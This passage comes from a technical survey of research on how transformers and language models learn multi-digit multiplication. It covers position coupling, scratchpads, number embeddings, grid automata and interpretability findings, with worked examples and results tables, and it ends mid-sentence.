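Two other encodings number the digits by their place. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, call theirs Abacus. It starts counting again at each number, from the units up. Cho and colleagues developed nearly the same idea independently as position coupling, which gives digits that belong to the same place the same position number. For 237 × 45 = 10,665, the position numbers are:

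| | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits for Abacus | 7 3 2 | 5 4 | 5 6 6 0 1 |
| Ordinary absolute positions | 1 2 3 | 5 6 | 8 9 10 11 12 |
| Abacus | 1 2 3 | 1 2 | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| Digits for position coupling | 2 3 7 | 4 5 | 5 6 6 0 1 |
| Position coupling | 6 7 8 | 7 8 | 8 7 6 5 4 |

Abacus writes all numbers with the units first, while this version of position coupling reverses only the answer. The 8 for the units is arbitrary. Both methods start the position numbers at a random value during training so that the network also learns the vectors for higher position numbers, which it needs for longer problems. The researchers choose the highest position number in advance, and that number limits the length the network can handle.

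When two numbers are added, digits with the same position number belong to the same column. In multiplication, the link between position numbers and columns is less direct. The hundreds digit of 237 × 45 has position number 6 in the coupled version. Its column sum is 2·5 + 3·4, which multiplies the first number's digits at positions 6 and 7 by the second number's digits at 8 and 7, respectively. The network still has to learn these offsets, but they stay the same when the first number is longer.

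Cho and colleagues trained networks to multiply numbers of 1 to 40 digits by two-digit numbers. Networks with at least two layers generalized well beyond 40 digits, up to 90 according to the paper's appendix and to 100 or more according to a later paper by the same group. One-layer networks couldn't learn even the training problems. Networks without position coupling did worse on longer numbers, whether they had no position encoding or an ordinary absolute one with a random starting point.

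The carry might seem to require all the lower digits of the first number, but four neighboring digits are enough when the answer starts with the units:

1. The column sum sₖ uses aₖ and aₖ₋₁.
2. The carry into column k comes from the running sum of the column below. Its column sum, sₖ₋₁, uses aₖ₋₁ and aₖ₋₂.
3. That running sum also includes an earlier carry. As in 4×4 products, the network can work this carry out from the answer digit just written and a rough estimate. The column sum sₖ₋₂ provides the estimate, using aₖ₋₂ and aₖ₋₃.

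The network can therefore use the same window of digits for every column, no matter how long the first number is.

Cho and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist. They construct a two-layer transformer with ten attention heads that solves N×2 problems for first numbers of up to

2^⌊(d − 34)/6⌋ − 3

digits, where d is the number of coordinates in the embedding and must be at least 46. With d = 94, for example, this gives 1,021 digits. In the first layer, two heads detect the units and tens digits of the multiplier. Heads in the second layer copy these, along with up to five digits of the first number.

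They also believe that no one-layer network can do the task, because theirs failed in training, but this is only weak evidence. The theorem also does not show that the trained networks use the constructed mechanism. For addition, Cho and colleagues compared a trained network's attention patterns with their construction and found a close match, but they report no such comparison for multiplication.

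#### When both numbers vary in length

McLeish and colleagues tested Abacus on products in which both numbers have up to 15 digits. They used a looped transformer that runs its input through the same block of four layers four times. It learned from questions and answers alone and reached nearly perfect accuracy on new problems within the training lengths. Cho and colleagues describe its results on longer numbers as poor. Abacus handled longer numbers much better in addition, where networks trained on numbers of up to 20 digits could add 100-digit numbers.

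The result within the training lengths is still remarkable compared with the 1% that Bai and colleagues' networks reached on 4×4 problems with standard training. McLeish and colleagues train on 20 million problems and sample every pair of lengths equally often. If their multiplication data follow the same design, about 89,000 of the problems are 4×4, only slightly more than Bai and colleagues' 80,800. But the network also trains on every shorter combination, which may help in the same way as Qiu and colleagues' easy examples.

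Abacus can't be the main reason for the success on four-digit numbers, because a looped network with a relative encoding called FIRE struggled only with the hardest problems in the training range. The repeated layers, the mixture of lengths and the larger amount of training are more likely reasons.

### Writing out the steps

A scratchpad makes longer products possible by breaking each one into steps that need only a few digits. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, combine one with position coupling. Their network first writes the product of the first number with each digit of the second, and then adds these products one at a time. Each token has three position numbers, one for each kind of place it can have. For 37 × 925 = 34,225, they are:

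| Part of the text | Digits as written | Place in the first number or its product | Digit of the multiplier | Place in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first number | 3 7 | 3 2 | 0 0 | 0 0 |
| multiplier | 9 2 5 | 0 0 0 | 3 2 1 | 0 0 0 |
| 37 × 5 | 5 8 1 | 2 3 4 | 1 1 1 | 2 3 4 |
| 37 × 2 | 4 7 0 | 2 3 4 | 2 2 2 | 3 4 5 |
| 37 × 9 | 3 3 3 | 2 3 4 | 3 3 3 | 4 5 6 |
| first total, 185 | 5 8 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 2 3 4 5 6 |
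| second total, 925 | 5 2 9 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 2 2 2 2 2 | 2 3 4 5 6 |
| answer, 34,225 | 5 2 2 4 3 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 3 3 3 3 3 | 2 3 4 5 6 |

A zero means the level isn't needed at that position. To write the 7 in 37 × 2 = 74, the network needs the 3 of 37, which has the same number at the first level, the 2 of 925, which has the same number at the second, and the carry from 7·2 = 14. To write the 9 in 925, it adds the 1 of 185, the 7 of 74, and a carry of 1. The 1 and the 7 both have the number 4 at the third level. Even with much longer factors, each new digit depends on only a few earlier ones.

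Cho and colleagues trained networks on multiplication problems of up to 10×10 digits. Their six-layer network with position coupling and a scratchpad had a median exact-match accuracy of at least 78.55% on all sizes up to 20×15. Networks with the same scratchpad but with either FIRE or no position encoding solved few problems beyond 12×12.

At 20×15, the network has to write about 870 tokens after the question, compared with about 330 at 10×10. If errors at different tokens are independent, 78.55% accuracy over 870 tokens requires about 99.97% accuracy per token. The drop in accuracy at longer lengths could therefore come from rare errors at individual tokens, even if the network follows the right procedure.

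Without a scratchpad, none of the networks learned the full training range, even with position coupling. This appears to conflict with McLeish and colleagues' success on 15×15 products, but their looped network applies 16 layers in total instead of six. Cho and colleagues didn't test a looped network here, so it is unclear whether the extra steps of computation explain the difference.

#### Turing Programs

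Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, use a scratchpad that copies the whole state of the calculation at every step and changes only a small part of it. The name refers to the Turing machine, a theoretical computer that changes one symbol at a time on a tape. For 4324 × 135, the steps go through the first number from its last digit:

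| Digit of 4324 | Digit × 135 | With previous carry | New answer digit | Next carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 540 | 540 | 0 | 54 |
| 2 | 270 | 324 | 4 | 32 |
| 3 | 405 | 437 | 7 | 43 |
| 4 | 540 | 583 | 3 | 58 |
| none left | 0 | 58 | 8 | 5 |
| none left | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Each line of the scratchpad contains the remaining digits of the first number, the multiplier, the current product, the carry and the answer so far. A letter replaces the current digit, such as "e" for 4 in 432e, so the network doesn't need to count places to find it. The new digits of the answer, read from the bottom line up, form 583740.

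Hou and colleagues' method requires reliable copying, and they chose their position encoding for that. Their encoding, Hard-ALiBi, is based on ALiBi, which lowers an attention score in proportion to distance, but it uses a sharp cutoff instead. Some heads can attend only to the most recent tokens, with windows that range from one to seven tokens, while the others can attend to all tokens so far and have no position encoding. The short-range heads can identify the few tokens just written, and the others can find the same sequence in the previous line and copy what comes next.

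A 12-layer network with 150 million parameters was trained on problems whose first number had up to 50 digits. When the first number had 100 digits, the network solved 97.1% of problems with one-digit multipliers and 96.8% with three-digit multipliers. In the published format, the working for a 100-digit by three-digit problem takes about 12,000 tokens. If mistakes are independent, 96.8% accuracy means the network makes fewer than three mistakes per million tokens.

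The copying method may fail on repetitive numbers. Hou and colleagues prove that a transformer-like program can carry out such steps for a long time, but they assume that no sequence of a certain length occurs twice in the text being copied. Their test numbers were random, and sufficiently long sequences of random digits almost never repeat. A number such as 373737…37 would break the assumption, so testing the network on such numbers would show how much it relies on this way of copying. They also acknowledge that accuracy on some of their tasks can fall soon after inputs exceed the training length, and that such long working isn't practical for ordinary language models.

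### Training and test lengths compared

| Method | Written steps | Training lengths | Result on other lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative encoding | no | up to 5×3 | 0% at 6×3 |
| Fine-tuning | no | up to 5×3, then 35×3 | no new lengths tested; 5×3 lost |
| Priming | no | up to 5×3, plus a few at 35×3 | no new lengths learned |
| Uniform encoding | no | up to 5×3 | 90% of original accuracy at 16×3 |
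| Abacus with looped layers | no | up to 15×15 | poor on longer numbers |
| Position coupling | no | up to 40×2 | works at 90×2 or more |
| Position coupling with scratchpad | yes | up to 10×10 | at least 78.55% up to 20×15 |
| Turing Programs | yes | up to 50×3 | 96.8% at 100×3 |

Three of these methods clearly work on lengths outside the training data when the multiplier has a fixed length of at most three digits. The only one that works when both numbers grow also writes out its steps. This is consistent with column multiplication, where each answer digit depends on a small window of digits and a bounded carry if the multiplier is short. When both factors are long, only a scratchpad keeps the number of digits used in each step small.

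In all four successful methods, the researchers also supplied much of the structure. They marked which digits have the same place value, separated the multiplier from the first number, or wrote a procedure for the network to imitate. The results show that transformers can apply such structure to longer numbers, but not that they discover it from short products.

These experiments from 2023 and 2024 measure accuracy and don't examine how the networks multiply. One simple intervention would be to swap the position numbers of the 4 and the 5 in 237 × 45 without changing the order of the digits in the text. A position-coupled network that takes each digit's place from its position number should then answer 12,798, the product of 237 and 54. If it still answered 10,665, it would be getting the order of the multiplier's digits from the text.

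## Digit order, number embeddings and grids

Position encodings mark each digit's position for a transformer. Researchers have also changed how the number itself is written, by reversing its digits, representing it as a single token or laying out a product on a grid.

### Starting with the units

The products 33333 × 3 = 99999 and 33334 × 3 = 100002 differ in every digit and in length, although only the last digit of the first factor has changed. A network that writes the highest digit first has to work out the carry through all the columns before it writes anything.

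If the answer starts with the units, the network can handle one column at a time. For 33334 × 3:

1. The units column gives 4·3 = 12, so the digit is 2 and the carry is 1.
2. The tens column gives 3·3 + 1 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1.
3. The hundreds digit needs the carry from the tens column. The product there was 9 and the written digit is 0, so the carry into that column must have been 1, and the carry out of it is 1 too.

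Step 3 uses the same shortcut as for the hundreds digit of a 4×4 product. With a one-digit multiplier, the shortcut works in every column because no carry exceeds 8. Each new digit depends on the multiplier, two digits of the first number and one digit of the answer, however long the first number is.

Qiu and colleagues varied the number of attention heads in a one-layer network that multiplies five-digit numbers by one digit:

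| Attention heads | Highest digit first | Units digit first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.2% | 83.6% |
| 2 | 85.3% | 96.3% |
| 3 | 89.8% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 90.1% | 100% |
| 6 | 91.2% | 99.9% |

Two attention heads with the units digit first do better than six with the highest digit first. Beyond three, extra heads mostly repeat what the others do, so they don't help with long carries.

Long division starts from the highest digit, so it makes a good control. When Qiu and colleagues reversed the digit order of a deeper network's answers, accuracy on division fell from 65.1% to 30.1%, although the same change had raised accuracy on 5×5 products. Writing the units first seems to help because it matches the direction of the carries, rather than because it is a simpler format in general.

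Padding with zeros turns the answers above into 099999 and 100002, so each place value always has the same position in the text. A network that writes the highest digit first then no longer has to determine the answer's length when it writes its first token. Short problems also train the same columns as long ones. However, someone has to choose the maximum length in advance.

In 2023 experiments by Shen and colleagues, writing the answer with the units digit first raised accuracy on 4×4-digit products from 73% to 100%. Both runs used padding, so the comparison shows the effect of digit order but not how much the padding contributes.

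### A whole number in one token

In modular multiplication, every number has its own learned embedding. That is impractical for numbers with many digits, but a program can calculate an embedding from the number's value. FoNE, short for Fourier Number Embedding, does this with circles. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, give a number one circle per digit, with periods 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The number 18 becomes:

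| Period | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 288° | 0.309 | −0.951 |
| 100 | 64.8° | 0.426 | 0.905 |

The four coordinates, followed by zeros, are added to a learned embedding that all numbers share.

Adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 18 + 64, the angles on the period-10 circle are 288° and 144°, which add up to a full turn plus 72°, the position of 2. On the period-100 circle, the angles are 64.8° and 230.4°, which add up to 295.2°, the position of 82. No separate carry is necessary because the period-100 circle represents the last two digits together.

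The network's output uses a slightly different code. Each pair of output coordinates represents one digit, and the decoder picks the nearest of ten points spaced 36° apart. The tens digit of 82 belongs at 288°, so the network has to remove the 7.2° that come from the units digit. Without this correction, the decoder would read 18 as 28, because the period-100 angle of 18 is 64.8°, which is closer to the point for 2 (72°) than to the point for 1 (36°).

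The network outputs all digits of the answer at once, so their order no longer matters. But it also can no longer use the digits it has already written as a shortcut to work out a carry.

Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from random weights and compared FoNE with other ways of writing numbers:

| Number format | Six-digit decimal addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100% | 98.56% |
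| One token per digit | 99.85% | 81.21% |
| Tokens of up to three digits | 97.94% | 8.05% |
| xVal (one vector scaled by the number's value) | 0.44% | 0% |

The longest number in the multiplication data has eight digit tokens, which suggests factors of up to four digits. The perfect multiplication score that Zhou and colleagues report elsewhere is for three-digit factors.

Starting the circles' periods at 5 instead of 10 reduced accuracy to 1.55% on integer addition and 3.67% on multiplication. Digits that differ by 5 share a point on a circle of period 5, so a network that calculated everything correctly but always wrote the smaller of the two possible digits would get about 1.6% of six-digit sums and just under 4% of three-digit products right. These networks may therefore have done the arithmetic well and failed only because their output code couldn't distinguish between those digits.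 Using periods 2, 5 and 10 together gave 99.99% accuracy on multiplication.

### Why a code for sums need not suit products

FoNE did much worse on a wider range of numbers. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested it on decimals from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ with up to 15 significant digits. They trained six-layer transformers on several number tasks and ordinary text at the same time, and also introduced a code of their own, BitTokens. Exact-match accuracy was:

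| Number format | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| BitTokens | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| One token per digit | 96.2% | 78.4% |
| Tokens of up to three digits | 92.6% | 29.0% |
| FoNE | 76.7% | 16.4% |
| xVal | 0.2% | 3.0% |

Competition between the tasks doesn't explain FoNE's result on multiplication, because training on multiplication alone barely improved it.

On FoNE's circles, addition is a rotation, but multiplication has no operation that simple. To find the last two digits of 18 × 64 = 1152 on the period-100 circle, one could multiply the angle of 18 by 64. This gives 4,147.2°, or 11 full turns plus 187.2°, which is the position of 52. But an error of 0.1° in the position of 18 would grow to 6.4°, nearly the distance between 52 and 54. If the two numbers were added instead, the same error would stay at 0.1°. The multiplier also changes with the other factor, so the network can't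 use one fixed operation for all products.

Kreitner and colleagues argue that a network has to recover the digits from the circles, multiply and add them by column, carry, and then turn the result back into angles. In support, they claim to prove that when coordinates have limited precision, every output circle depends on many input circles. This claim is too strong, because the units digit of a product of whole numbers depends only on the two units digits. Their argument is more convincing for the higher digits, which depend on many input digits. Even there, it shows only that the circles require extra work, which networks may be able to learn. The 98.56% that Zhou and colleagues measured suggests that they can when the numbers are short.

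Networks that multiply modulo a prime avoid this problem by placing each number according to its discrete logarithm. Kreitner and colleagues tried something similar with ordinary logarithms. Multiplication became a rotation, but addition no longer had a simple rule. They then tried to give the network both codes and have it select between them, but this failed.

### Bits in place of circles

BitTokens use IEEE 754, the standard format in which computers store decimals. It has one bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the digits after the binary point. In binary, 5 is 1.01 × 2² and 7 is 1.11 × 2². The format stores the exponent with 1,023 added, so the code for 5 is:

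- sign: 0
- exponent: 10000000001, which is 1,025
- remaining digits: 01, followed by 50 zeros

Each bit becomes one coordinate with the value −1 or 1. The network also receives the bits of the reciprocal, here 1/5, which helps with division. It predicts each bit of the answer separately.

In binary, 5 is 1.01 × 2² and 7 is 1.11 × 2². To multiply them, one adds the exponents, 2 + 2 = 4, and multiplies 1.01 by 1.11, which gives 10.0011. The product is 10.0011 × 2⁴, or 1.00011 × 2⁵, which is 35.

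The partial products are also much simpler in binary. The product of two bits a and b is 1 only if both are 1, and a single unit can compute it as ReLU(a + b − 1) if the bits are written as 0 and 1. Two decimal digits have 100 possible pairs and products up to 81.

The choice of base strongly affects multiplication. Kreitner and colleagues scored answers by roughly the share of the 15 leading digits that were correct before the first error. When they changed BitTokens from base 2 to base 10, the score for multiplication fell from 0.99 to 0.53, while addition fell only from 0.99 to 0.94. FoNE, which also works in base 10, scored 0.30 on multiplication, so much of its gap to BitTokens may come from the base rather than from the circles.

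The order of the training problems matters too. Kreitner and colleagues started with factors that have few nonzero digits and gradually added harder ones. Without this curriculum, the multiplication scores changed as follows:

| Number format | With curriculum | Without curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| BitTokens | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| One token per digit | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| FoNE | 0.30 | 0.29 |

So the bit code isn't enough by itself. Factors with few nonzero digits probably help in the same way as Qiu and colleagues' easy examples. FoNE barely benefits, perhaps because the network must first recover the digits from the circles even in an easy problem.

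### Multiplying 5 by 7 on a grid

Wei gives the network the partial products themselves. Two binary numbers with n bits each become a grid with 2n rows and n columns, and the cell in row i and column j starts with aᵢbⱼ. Written with the units first, 5 is 1, 0, 1 and 7 is 1, 1, 1, so the grid starts like this:

| Row | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ones) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (twos) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
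| 2 (fours) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two things then happen at every step:

1. Each value outside column 0 moves one row down and one column to the left. Since i + j stays the same, every partial product reaches column 0 in the row of its own place value.
2. Each cell in column 0 keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the cell below. New partial products arrive at the same time.

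Column 0 develops as follows:

| Steps done | Ones | Twos | Fours | Eights | Sixteens | Thirty-twos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All the partial products are present after two steps, and a carry then moves up from the fours place. The result is 1 + 2 + 32 = 35. A sixth step changes nothing, so the process stops.

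#### Learning the rule

Wei trained a neural cellular automaton to carry out these steps. This small network uses the same 321 weights to update every cell from its 3×3 neighborhood, and rounds the result to a whole number.

The network receives two numbers for each cell, its value v and cos(πv). The second is a Fourier feature, the parity wave of period 2. It makes both parts of the carry rule linear:

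- remainder = ½ − ½ cos(πv)
- carry = ½v − ¼ + ¼ cos(πv)

Taking a remainder is normally the hard, nonlinear part of carrying, but here the input already encodes the remainder. A decimal version would need nine waves to make remainders modulo 10 linear in the same way.

The training examples used numbers of 2 to 6 bits. For each one, Wei ran the correct rule for a random number of steps and trained the network to predict the next grid. Training took about 15 seconds. In testing, the network ran on its own until the grid stopped changing. It got every test product right at every length up to 4,096 bits per factor, where products have up to 2,467 decimal digits. The longer tests used 50 random pairs per length. All ten training runs with different random seeds generalized.

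The network can handle such long numbers because its cells never hold a value larger than 3. A new value in column 0 is the sum of a remainder, a carry and an arriving partial product, each at most 1. Multiplying 7 × 7 already produces a 3, so short numbers cover the full range of values, and longer ones only add steps. By contrast, a complete column sum for two 4,096-bit numbers can be as large as 4,096.

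The random 4,096-bit test problems took only about 4,106 steps, because carries rarely travel far in random numbers. Problems built like 5 × 7, such as (2⁴⁰⁹⁶ − 1) × (2⁴⁰⁹⁵ + 1), would take about twice as many steps, because a carry has to cross half of the answer after the last partial product arrives.

#### Transformers on the same grid

Wei also trained five other networks on the same grids: three small transformers, a Mamba network (which reads the cells as a sequence) and an MLP that processes each cell separately. All five failed on numbers longer than those in training. According to Wei, they predicted single steps perfectly but couldn't repeat them reliably. In the transformers, attention weights add up to 1 over all cells, so a pattern learned on a small grid can be diluted on a larger one.

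The claim about perfect single steps can't be right for the MLP, because it has no access to the contents of neighboring cells. One of the transformers has no position encoding, so unless its attention is restricted to earlier cells, it can't distinguish neighboring cells from the rest. The two transformers with position encodings are fairer comparisons, but their failures show only that global attention didn't learn a stable local rule in this setup. Wei didn't test a transformer whose attention is limited to neighboring cells, which would be much closer to the automaton.

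### Is long-range dependency a mirage?

Wei calls the long-range dependency of multiplication a "mirage", meaning that it disappears under a different combination of layout and architecture that also has a simpler rule and generalizes better. The automaton meets these conditions if "dependency" means how far information travels in a single step.

But the answer still depends on distant digits. Changing 33333 to 33334 changes the highest digit of its product with 3 in any layout. On the grid, this influence passes from cell to cell over many steps. Wei doesn't count that as long-range dependency, just as sunlight that takes eight minutes to arrive isn't action at a distance. This is a reasonable use of the term, but Bai and colleagues use it to mean that a middle digit depends on many pairs of input digits, which is still true on the grid.

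The experiment also gives the automaton a lot of help that standard training doesn't provide:

- The grid already contains all the partial products and sends each one to the right place through a fixed geometry.
- Training shows the correct result of every single step of a known algorithm, so the network never has to discover the algorithm from final answers.
- The number of steps grows with the length of the numbers, while a transformer that answers directly has a fixed number of layers for each token.

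In these respects, the automaton is closer to scratchpad methods such as Turing Programs, which also supervise each step and take more steps for longer numbers. Since these methods work on ordinary sequences and can also handle longer numbers than those in training, supervised steps may explain a good part of the automaton's success. Training the automaton only on final products would show how much the layout contributes by itself.

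Wei is right that multiplication isn't inherently hard to learn, since a tiny network can learn an exact rule for it, but this doesn't explain why transformers fail on digit sequences. The grid also needs a lot of computation, because it has on the order of n² cells and takes on the order of n steps, so the total work grows with n³.

### Small steps inside an embedding

*Neural Isomorphic Fields* (Sadeghi, Momtazi and Safabakhsh, 2026) combines a number embedding with a staged calculation like Wei's. A transformer reads the digits of a number and turns them into one embedding with a separate slot for each decimal place. Two other networks then add or multiply embeddings directly to produce the embedding of the result.

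The multiplication network splits a product into steps whose values are no larger than those in addition, and training supervises each step. This avoids large column sums, which could reach 2,025 in the product of two 25-digit numbers. Like Wei's automaton, the network follows a procedure that its designers chose.

The embedding has to be trained together with the operations. When Sadeghi and colleagues trained it only to reproduce the original digits, the operations failed on products. An embedding can therefore contain every digit and still work poorly for multiplication, as FoNE also suggests.

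After joint training on numbers of up to 25 digits, the system passed at least 99.9% of tests of rules such as a(b + c) = ab + ac. It also exceeded 99.7% on both operations with numbers of up to 200 digits, but only when their parts stayed within the training lengths. The benefit was smaller inside a language model, where switching on the trained operations raised accuracy on word problems with 14- to 20-digit numbers from 12.0% to 39.7%.

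## How pretrained language models multiply

General-purpose language models learn arithmetic while learning to predict text, whereas the networks in the previous sections were trained on little besides arithmetic. To study how these models multiply, researchers have analyzed their mistakes and, less often, examined their hidden states.

### Accuracy without written steps

At least some large models now multiply far better without a calculator or written steps than models did a few years ago. Qiu and colleagues report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, got 43% of three-digit products and 13% of four-digit products right. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) made 13 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, answer immediately. One of them, the open model Qwen3.5-397B, got 90.6% of four-digit products right.

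Small models are much weaker. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave 16,991 problems to five open models that are small enough to run on ordinary hardware. Two of them appear here next to the larger models:

| Model | 2×2 | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 43% | 13% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | – | – | 90.6% | – |
| Qwen3.5-2B | – | 26.5% | – | – |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 40% | 2.6% | – | – |

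The prompts differ between models, so only large gaps in their results are informative. For example, each prompt for Qwen3.5-397B included ten solved examples before the problem, while the prompts for the two small models included none.

Written reasoning still helps models. Baherwani and colleagues note that models do better with a standard chain of thought than with any of the meaningless filler text they tried instead. Commercial models often pass longer calculations to a calculator, so users may never see how well the models multiply unaided.

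*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that accuracy depends strongly on the total number of digits times the number of nonzero digits. By this measure, 4000 × 3000 scores 8 · 2 = 16, while 4123 × 3567, which also has eight digits in total, scores 8 · 8 = 64. Zeros remove partial products, as in Qiu and colleagues' easy examples.

### Right first digits and wrong last digits

The last digit of a product depends on only one pair of digits, yet older language models often got it wrong while getting the first digit right. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, measured this on Llama 2 and Mistral. They switched off a random tenth of the network's units, repeated each prediction 100 times, and recorded how much confidence the model had in the correct digit. For Llama 2-13B, the averages over ten problems per size were:

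| Size | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, when given all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 3×3 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 4×4 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 5×5 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

Finding the first digit of a product rarely requires the whole calculation. For 592 × 392 = 232,064, Gambardella and colleagues suggest that the model rounds to 600 × 400 = 240,000, which has the same first digit, 2. Exceptions occur only when the product is very close to a value where the first digit changes, such as 199,999, which is just below 200,000.

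The low confidence in the last digit is harder to explain, because any of these models could memorize 2·2 = 4. With random factors, a model that always wrote 0 would get the last digit right 27% of the time, so a confidence of 0.13 suggests that the models often don't write a digit there. For example, with 592 × 392, the most common prediction for the sixth digit was the end of the answer. Both solved examples in that prompt had five-digit answers, which may have led the model to stop early. An answer like 23264, which drops a middle digit, has the correct last digit but would fail a test of the sixth digit.

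Gambardella and colleagues offer a different explanation for the higher confidence in the last column. They suggest that a model can detect that its earlier digits are wrong and then continues with more wrong output. Comparing the last digit the model writes with the correct last digit, whatever the answer's length, would help show how much of the effect comes from length.

The problem also disappears with training. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 64,800 products of three- to five-digit numbers. The models then got more than 95% of the first and last digits right, but only about 10% of the middle digits. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained from random weights.

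### Tokens with several digits

Llama 2 and Mistral use one token per digit, so multi-digit tokens can't explain their errors. Qwen and Gemma also use one token per digit, but Llama 3 has a single token for every number up to 999.

With three-digit tokens, the model writes 232064 as 232 and 064. It outputs the last three digits in one step, as one of a thousand possible tokens, so it can't write the hundreds and tens first and use them to compute the units. The tokens may also not line up with place values. If the tokenizer groups digits from the left, 41779965 becomes 417, 799 and 65 instead of 41, 779 and 965.

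Multi-digit tokens made multiplication much harder for Zhou and colleagues' small transformers, but pretrained models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of tokenization by comparing them. Bolton and colleagues put spaces between the digits so that each digit would be a separate token for Llama-3.2-3B, but its accuracy was still low.

A model can handle digits separately even when a single token contains several of them. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate pathways for units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which both use multi-digit tokens. Despite its title, the paper is about ordinary addition and subtraction, so it's unclear whether the same pathways help with multiplication.

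### Wrong digits with the right parity

When Qwen3.5-2B gets the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit usually has the same parity as the correct one. Bolton and colleagues found this in 92.7% of 3,542 wrong tens digits, compared with about 44% for random wrong digits. For 47 × 38 = 1786, for example, a typical error would be 1746 rather than 1756.

They suggest that the model stores parity more reliably than the exact digit. This would make sense if the model used something like the pentagonal prism in Bai and colleagues' network, where an error on the period-5 circle alone would leave the parity correct.

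But a model could produce this pattern with a simple rule for remainders modulo 4, without tracking the parity of the tens digit or adding up the tens column. If the units digit is right, then the tens digit has the right parity exactly when the whole product has the right remainder modulo 4. That remainder depends only on the factors' remainders modulo 4. For 47 and 38, these are 3 and 2. Their product is 6, which leaves a remainder of 2, as do both 1786 and 1746.

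Other results from the same model also make a single rule for the tens column unlikely. Of the 3,542 wrong tens digits, 2,920 come from problems in which neither factor has more than two digits. The error rate is 32% on these problems and 8% on larger ones. In both groups, the tens digit depends only on the last two digits of each factor, so a single rule should fail about equally often. One possible reason for the difference is that longer answers give the model more tokens in which to calculate before it reaches the tens digit.

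Errors in the highest digits are different. Most are off by one, 64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column, as one would expect from a slightly inaccurate estimate of the product's size. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers are off by only 1.1% on average.

The parity pattern is much weaker in the other two Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in Llama and Gemma. Bolton and colleagues didn't examine hidden states, so the link to parity waves is still a guess.

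### The number helix

The best evidence of how pretrained models represent numbers comes from addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They describe a number's hidden state as a linear map applied to nine coordinates:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

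A line and one circle together form an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring, on which a number moves forward as it goes round. Here four circles share the same line. The circles of period 2, 5 and 10 describe the units digit, while the line and the circle of period 100 describe the number's approximate size. (The sine for period 2 is always 0 for whole numbers.)

To test whether GPT-J uses these coordinates, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with a different first number and replaced that number's hidden state with a helix fitted to the correct one. They then measured how much the logit of the correct answer rose. They also tried this with a task they describe as multiplication, a × 1.5 for even values of a:

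| What they inserted | a + b | a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The full hidden state | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.65 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 4.85 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 | 4.84 |

The helix restores 86% of the full effect for addition, more than the principal components, which are the nine directions in which the hidden states vary most. For multiplication by 1.5, it restores 66%, which is less than the principal components and barely more than a polynomial, which has no periodic terms.

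The helix may do worse on this task because it has no circle of period 20. Both 2 and 12 end in 2, but 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 12 × 1.5 = 18, so the last digit of the answer depends on *a* modulo 20. The circles of period 2, 5 and 10 put 2 and 12 at the same point. The line and the circle of period 100 separate them, but are better suited to representing a number's approximate size. Adding a circle of period 20 to the fit would test this explanation.

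Multiplication by 1.5 is also a very limited test because the multiplier never changes, so the model can apply the same operation every time, as it can when it adds a constant. A product like 47 × 38 needs an operation that depends on both numbers. As Kreitner and colleagues pointed out for FoNE, there is no simple operation of this kind for numbers represented on circles.

For addition, Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the later steps in GPT-J. Attention heads move the helices of both numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. They couldn't isolate how the MLPs combine the two helices, and they didn't trace these steps for multiplication.

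### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied products of two varying numbers. Their main model was Llama3-8B, and they used factors from 0 to 300 whose product fits into one token, so nearly all products are below 1,000. They looked for the parts of the model that matter as follows:

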